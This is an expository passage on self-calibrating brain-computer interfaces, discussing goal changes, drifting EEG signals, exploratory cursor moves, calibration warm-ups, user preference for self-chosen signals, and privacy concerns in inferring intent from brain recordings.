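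Iturrate and colleagues propose a reset function that models two possible targets instead of one, but they leave it to future work. On the grid, there are 600 ways to choose a first and a second target. If the target could have changed after any of the first 99 moves of a 100-move session, the machine would have to test 59,400 combinations, each with its own decoder. Considering only a few possible change times would make this manageable.

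A change of goal does less harm once the machine has a good decoder from earlier tasks, since it can then discard old evidence about the target without relearning what the signals mean. A user with a spare button could also press it to start over, though this wouldn't help someone who can communicate only through EEG.

### Signals that change

Grizou and colleagues assume that the relation between signals and meanings is fixed, but they note that it may not be. Brain signals depend on the experimental protocol, the length of the session and how often the machine makes mistakes. People may also change their signals if they think the machine has misunderstood them.

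The machine's error rate is a particular problem because it falls as the machine learns. Iturrate and colleagues note that error rates fixed at 20% or 30% have produced brain responses that are easier to tell apart.

Suppose responses to errors are 1 unit stronger than responses to correct moves at first, and 2 units stronger later, when errors are rare. A decoder trained on the early signals puts its boundary half a unit above the average response to a correct move. Later, the best boundary is a full unit above that average, so the decoder mistakes too many correct moves for errors.

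The machine can detect such a change by checking whether its decoder predicts recent signals less accurately than older ones. It can then drop its oldest signals, as in the simulations with recordings from two tasks, though this leaves fewer examples to train on. The same approach could work for fatigue that sets in slowly.

A deliberate change of code is harder to handle. If a user thinks the machine has confused "yes" with "no" and swaps them to help, the code changes from $c$ to $-c$. Since each signal is $c$ times the implied label, this has the same effect as keeping the code and changing to a task with the opposite labels. After equal time with each code, the signals no longer favour the right task.

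Some changes to the teacher's signals are harmless. Grizou writes that the relation between actions and meanings may change while the PIN interface is in use, yet he also tells users to keep to one colour pattern. These statements are compatible if we distinguish new signals from reused ones. A user can start pressing an unused button for yellow without causing a contradiction. But if the interface has already learned that the left button means yellow and the user presses it for grey, the interface will eliminate the digit they are trying to enter.

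People do reuse signals in this way. Youssef (2016), in *Proto-communication, Social Bonding and Persuasiveness for Minimally Designed Robots*, studied a dish-shaped robot that moves around a table in response to knocks. In a first experiment, one person knocked while another had to work out what the knocks meant and steer the robot to several points on the table. Youssef then built a robot that learned each user's knocking patterns by itself. But the patterns changed each time a user returned for a new session, mainly because users had forgotten what they had taught the robot. Some did not realise they were using different instructions.

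To remind users of their earlier code, Youssef had the robot make wordless sounds along with its visible movements, which helped them keep to it. The sounds had to stay the same between teaching and later use, and an attempt to vary them backfired. A self-calibrating machine could also test at the start of each session whether the old decoder still fits, and learn a new one if it does not.

*Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* studies the same problem with an experiment in which two people must invent a way to communicate over a restricted channel to solve a task together. Researchers can follow how the code develops from what each person does. Such codes may therefore still be changing while the machine is trying to learn them, whereas the algorithm assumes that the teacher has settled on one from the first signal.

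### Moves that look like misunderstandings

A self-calibrating cursor sometimes moves purely to gather information about what the user's signals mean. When such a move goes in the wrong direction, the user can't tell whether it is exploration or the result of a misinterpreted signal. Iturrate and colleagues mention this as a possible source of confusion, since the system has no separate calibration phase in which users would expect odd behaviour.

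The algorithm assumes that people judge an exploratory move like any other. If they approve of it because they think the cursor is trying something out, the machine learns from a false label. They may also stop paying attention, or change their signals because they think the earlier ones did not work. In any of these cases, the verdicts should fit the accepted target less well during exploration than afterwards. But weaker ErrPs at high error rates would produce a similar pattern, so the comparison would not prove that users were confused.

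Clear instructions about which moves to call correct should have limited the problem for the volunteers on the grid. Experimenters could compare exploratory and random moves at the same error rate, and tell only half the users that the cursor is exploring. The cursor could also change colour while it explores, but this might alter the brain responses the system is learning.

The PIN interface avoids the difficulty because the user answers the same kind of question throughout. A new pattern of yellow and grey digits looks the same to the user whether it is used to identify the digit or the colours of the buttons.

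### Whether people want to choose their own signals

In 2014, Grizou and colleagues asked whether people want to choose their signals freely and whether doing so would make them more efficient. They pointed out that users normally learn to operate a machine from instructions. Several years later, Grizou wrote on his web page that he was still looking for an application that would be useful to more people. In his introduction to the PIN interface, he says the main reason for removing the colours from the buttons was intellectual curiosity.

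There is more evidence about speed than about preference. In the timed test of the PIN interface described earlier, people entered PINs more slowly with nine black buttons than with two coloured ones, but this does not show which version people would choose. Grizou reports that students and staff at his institute stayed engaged with the vault challenge for many days, but they were trying to crack a code, so their interest is weak evidence that they would want to enter their own PIN this way. In the rotated-mouse experiment, the adaptive interface did not make people feel significantly more in control.

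Youssef's robot shows that choosing one's own signals has a drawback, because people have to remember them. With a printed label, the user doesn't have to. The thesis does not show whether people would have remembered prescribed knocks any better.

Even people who want to choose their own signals may not need self-calibration. Grizou describes calibrating the interface directly by having users paint each button yellow or grey before they start. With nine buttons, this takes nine taps, and users then need only three or four clicks per digit. Self-calibration has a clearer advantage when the user wants to hide the code from onlookers, or when the signals are brain responses, which users can't label this way.

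A fair test would give all participants the same number of buttons and compare prescribed colours, colours painted in advance and colours the interface must infer. It would measure errors and preference as well as speed, and test what participants remember a week later.

### The case for a short calibration first

Iturrate and colleagues suggested a few minutes of conventional calibration, which might have helped the users whose decoders performed worse because of the machine's wrong labels. It could also help the machine detect when one of its assumptions fails.

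A few labelled signals show the machine which reading of two mirror-image tasks is right, and also give it a baseline for judging its later results. In the row of cells, the machine could not tell whether 80% accuracy came from noisy signals or a missing target. If it could read the user's signals almost perfectly during the warm-up, a missing target, a change of goal or a change in the signals becomes a much more likely explanation.

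The warm-up could be short for these purposes. Sixty moves take a little over three minutes on the grid. If the decoder is 80% accurate, sixty independent test signals measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish a user at 80% from one at 95%, but not from one at 85%. Sixty moves are too few to train a good EEG decoder, because at the usual error rate of 20%, only 12 of them would be errors. Most of the learning would still have to happen during self-calibration.

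It may be hard to predict who needs a longer warm-up. Iturrate and colleagues expected that people who required more responses for conventional calibration would also need more moves to reach their first self-calibrated target. They found no correlation ($r = 0.02$), but with only eight users they could easily have missed a moderate one.

A warm-up is less convenient, since the user must follow instructions and the designer must decide when to stop. It also protects only against later problems. If the user misunderstands the instructions during the warm-up, the machine starts with false labels that it treats as certain. It would be safer to give these labels a high but limited weight, so that later signals can outweigh them. Iturrate and colleagues proposed the combination without testing it. The right length for the warm-up probably depends on how serious a wrong target would be.

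### Inferring what a person did not mean to say

Conventional calibration requires a person to cooperate by sitting through a session and responding as instructed, so they know that the machine is learning to interpret their signals. A self-calibrating system needs only the recordings, the list of events that the person saw and a set of possible intentions.

In the CURSOR study, Grizou and colleagues warn that inferring intent without explicit consent raises privacy concerns. They call for systems that can explain their predictions and for ways to assess confidence in those predictions. They weigh the privacy concerns against the benefit to people with severe motor impairments who cannot give reliable feedback in any other way.

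Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, use the term *intrinsic feedback* for signals such as error-related potentials (ErrPs), which they distinguish from deliberate signals like button presses and from social cues like facial expressions. They see it as an advantage that people can give this feedback automatically and even unconsciously. This saves the teacher effort, but the teacher may also be unable to withhold an answer. Poole and Lee also review research that links EEG to attention, frustration and fatigue. The same recordings can therefore contain information about these states, and consent to the use of ErrPs for moving a cursor does not cover that information.

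Self-calibration also lets researchers analyse a recording long after the session. The machine can test new hypotheses on old data, including ones that nobody had in mind when the person agreed to take part. Privacy rules prevented Grizou and colleagues from sharing their original EEG data, so they released an encoded version. Encoding can make the raw signals harder to recover, but the encoded data must still contain information about which face the person was thinking of if other researchers are to repeat the search.

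Present systems are far from being able to read minds in secret. Participants in the CURSOR study gave written consent, wore electrodes and counted the pictures of the target, with a prize for the most accurate count. The search combined thousands of responses from 29 people. A person who ignored the pictures would probably produce a much weaker P300.

But the relative stopping rule is a poor safeguard when the person is not trying to communicate, because the machine can only compare the intentions on its list, and theirs is missing. If the signals are mostly noise, the machine will probably not reach the threshold, as in the simulations with barely separable signals. But if the person reacts consistently to something else, such as one face they find familiar, the machine may treat this as a choice.

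Designers could require a deliberate signal to start and stop the recording, show the inferred goal before acting on it, and delete the raw data afterwards. These measures are hardest to apply for people who can communicate only through EEG. The machine cannot reliably get their permission before it has learned to interpret their answers, and if it confuses "yes" with "no", it will treat a refusal as consent. A family member or doctor may have to decide at first, and the machine should ask the person again once it can tell "yes" from "no" on questions with known answers.
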